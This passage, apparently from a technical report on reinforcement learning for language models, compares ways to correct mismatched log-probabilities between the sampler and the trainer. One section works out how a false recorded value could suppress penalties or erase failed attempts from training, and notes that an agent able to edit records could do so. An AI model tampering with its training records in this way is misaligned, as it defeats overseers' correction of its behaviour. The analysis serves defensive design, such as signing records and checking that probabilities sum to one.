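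The geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power $1/T$, is 1.1 for both. Li gives 0.999 to 1.001 as typical limits for it, but these may be too narrow for some models. Ma and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model had an average mismatch of 0.0015 nats, which corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.9985, so these limits would reject most of its correct records.

### Removing the drift or the ratio

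Marek and Ryabinin subtract the drift directly instead of reweighting tokens. Their method, score centering, takes the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability and subtracts the average gradient over all tokens that the rollout engine might have sampled:

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t) - \sum_v \mu(v)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(v).$$

In the three-token example, this correction subtracts $(0.10, -0.08, -0.02)$ and leaves an average of zero when all advantages are equal. The correction depends on the context but not on which token was sampled, so sampling a rare token cannot make it very large.

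The trainer needs more than one recorded log-probability per token. Marek and Ryabinin store the 128 most likely tokens at each position and approximate the rest with the trainer's probabilities, scaled to sum to the remaining probability. Storing 32 worked equally well. Training took at most 1% longer than with the other methods, but the records are larger. With 4 bytes for each token ID and 4 for each value, 128 entries take about 1 KB per token, or 51 MB for a trajectory of 50,000 tokens.

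Score centering helped most under severe mismatch. These are the training accuracies of the 30-billion-parameter model:

| Sampler | Score centering | Truncation at 2 | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating-point model | Stable | Stable | 58%, stable |
| The same with a 4-bit attention cache | 52% | 51% | Collapsed within 200 steps |
| 8-bit integer model with a 4-bit integer cache | 30% | 12% | Below 5% |

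When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, combining score centering with truncation or masking worked better than score centering alone. Score centering removes the drift but still measures which tokens help under the sampler's distribution, and this limitation matters more as the sampler's weights get older. The experiments used answers of at most 1,024 tokens and deliberately large mismatches, so they are weaker evidence about long answers with ordinary rounding differences.

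Xie and colleagues remove the ratio altogether. Their loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t m_t\, \rho_t\, A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t), \qquad \rho_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \text{sign}(A_t)\,(\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{old}}) > 0.1,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The old probability only determines whether a token still contributes to the update. With eight updates per batch, switching from recomputed to recorded values barely changed accuracy, from 0.873 to 0.866 in mathematics and from 0.672 to 0.669 in coding. With 32 updates per batch, the same switch lowered mathematics accuracy from 0.875 to 0.794.

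*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also replaces ratio clipping with a mask based on how far the distribution has moved, but it keeps the ratio in the gradient. Xie and colleagues tested changing the clipping rule and removing the ratio separately, with 32 updates per batch. On coding tasks, training collapsed with the ratio and stayed stable without it under either clipping rule. Zhang, Kim and colleagues found that clipping mattered more than the ratio on their number puzzle, but they took only two gradient steps per batch, which gives the ratio less room to grow. Removing the ratio also biases the gradient, and with four to eight updates per batch, keeping it sometimes gave a more accurate estimate of the true gradient.

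Another method lets the trainer calculate the sampling probability itself. *ScaleRLT* (2026) trains looped transformers, which reuse the same layers several times for each token. It replays the finished answer in the order in which the rollout engine processed it, without calculating gradients, and combines the result with the trainer's ordinary log-probability:

$$\log \pi = \log \pi_{\text{trainer}} + \text{stopgrad}\big(\log \pi_{\text{replay}} - \log \pi_{\text{trainer}}\big).$$

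The probability's value comes from the replay, and its gradient comes from the trainer. If the replay matches the rollout bit for bit, the trainer gets the sampling probability without relying on the rollout record. With several updates per batch, the trainer would have to repeat the replay at every update.

### How far a wrong record can move the gradient

These methods are meant to correct unintentional numerical differences, but they also determine how much harm a false log-probability can do. The results below are derived from the formulas above, not taken from a published source. They assume that the token IDs are correct, that the two programs would otherwise agree, and that the trainer is at its first update, so $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{old}}$.

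The exact weight is $e^3 \approx 20$ if a recorded log-probability is 3 nats too low, and $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ if it is 3 nats too high. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the token's gradient. In the middle column, the true probability is 0.50 and the recorded probability is 0.025. In the last column, they are 0.02 and 0.40.

| Method | Record 3 nats too low | Record 3 nats too high |
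|---|---|---|
| Recompute-only | 1 | 1 |
| Bypass, positive advantage | 0 | 0.05 |
| Bypass, negative advantage | 20 | 0 |
| Exact weight | 20 | 0.05 |
| Truncation at 2 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Calibrated cap | 2.15 | 0.05 |
| Two-sided masking, 0.5 to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio-free loss with recorded values, positive advantage | 0 | 1 |
| Ratio-free loss with recorded values, negative advantage | 1 | 0 |

Truncation therefore stops a false record from multiplying a gradient by 20, but the record can still remove 95% of the gradient. Someone could protect a bad action from its penalty just by recording a higher probability for it.

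The weight, like the PPO ratio under bypass, cannot fall below the token's probability, so a false value can remove at most 5% of the gradient at position 9 of the calculator example. It can remove much more at uncertain tokens, which often matter most for learning.

Setting a minimum weight can damage ordinary training. When Yu, Zhao and colleagues added a lower limit of $(1+p_t)/2$ to their calibrated cap, average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 6.01%. The reason is unclear, since training with every weight equal to 1 reached 30.99%.

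Two-sided masking drops the token in both cases, so a large error can erase a reward or penalty but cannot reverse or magnify it. Masking keeps tokens with moderate errors. For example, a record 1.5 nats too low gives a weight of 4.5, which is inside IcePop's range, whereas truncation would reduce it to 2. The calibrated cap is strictest for confident tokens. At position 9, a record 0.3 nats too low would give a weight of 1.35 under the other two methods and 1.12 under the calibrated cap.

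With sequence rejection, one false log-probability can remove a whole answer from training. Suppose a correct record of 4,000 tokens has an average $w_t - 1 - \log w_t$ of 0.0008 and the limit is 0.001. A recorded value that is 3 nats too low adds 0.0040 to the average, and one that is 3 nats too high adds 0.0005, so either error would cause a rejection. An agent able to edit log-probabilities could remove its failed attempts from training by changing one number in each. If the trainer had already computed the group's advantages, the successful attempts would keep their full rewards. Rejections need the same checks for bias as the quarantined records discussed earlier.

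Score centering behaves differently because the recorded distribution enters by subtraction. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(v)$ on the logits is $e_v - \pi_\theta$, where $e_v$ has a 1 for token $v$ and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the average gives

$$(e_a - \pi_\theta) - (\mu - \pi_\theta) = e_a - \mu.$$

The trainer's probabilities cancel, so the gradient depends only on the sampled token and the recorded distribution. Its length is at most $\sqrt{2}$, so a wrong record cannot make the gradient arbitrarily large but can make a small one much larger. At position 9, the gradient on the sampled token's logit should be 0.05. If the recorded log-probability is 3 nats too low, the gradient becomes 0.95, or 19 times as large.

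Storing many values per position makes such an error easier to detect, because probabilities have to add up to 1. Lowering the value in this example from 0.95 to 0.05 would leave 90% of the probability outside the 128 recorded tokens, whereas that share averaged less than 0.1% in nearly all of Marek and Ryabinin's tests. Raising a value without lowering the others could push the total above 1. To pass this check, a forger would have to alter the whole list consistently.

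No weighting rule can do much about small errors. A recorded log-probability that is 0.1 nats too low multiplies most gradients by 1.11 under both truncation and masking. Li describes an option to divide all weights by their batch average. This would cancel an error shared by every token, but not an error confined to failed attempts. Finding those errors depends on signing the records and comparing probabilities across many tokens.

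### Options compared

The last column covers only false log-probabilities, but a false token ID can cause errors in every method. The extra forward pass is unnecessary when the trainer makes only one update per batch.

| Option | Cost | Bias with a correct record | Exposure to a false log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute-only | One extra forward pass | Ignores the mismatch, so drift can build up | None |
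| Bypass | None | Mismatch uses up part of the clip range | Can remove rewards and penalties, or multiply a penalty without limit unless the trainer also caps the ratio |
| Truncated weight | One extra forward pass | Some, mostly on uncertain tokens | At most doubles a gradient, but can nearly remove it for an unlikely token |
| Calibrated cap | One extra forward pass | Some, spread more evenly | Multiplies a gradient by at most 3.3, with the same suppression as truncation |
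| Two-sided masking | One extra forward pass | Loses tokens on which the programs disagree | Large errors remove the token, and smaller ones multiply its gradient by 0.5 to 5 |
| Truncated weight with sequence rejection | One extra forward pass | Loses some answers, and can favor short ones | One false value can remove a whole answer |
| Score centering | About 1 KB more data per token with 128 entries | Removes drift, but still measures the learning signal under the sampler | Bounded, but can greatly enlarge a confident token's small gradient |
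| Ratio-free loss with recomputed values | One extra forward pass | Grows as the model moves away from the sampler | None |
| Exact rollout engine or exact replay | Slower sampling or a replay pass, plus engineering work | None from numerical mismatch | None, because the trainer can calculate the sampling probability itself |
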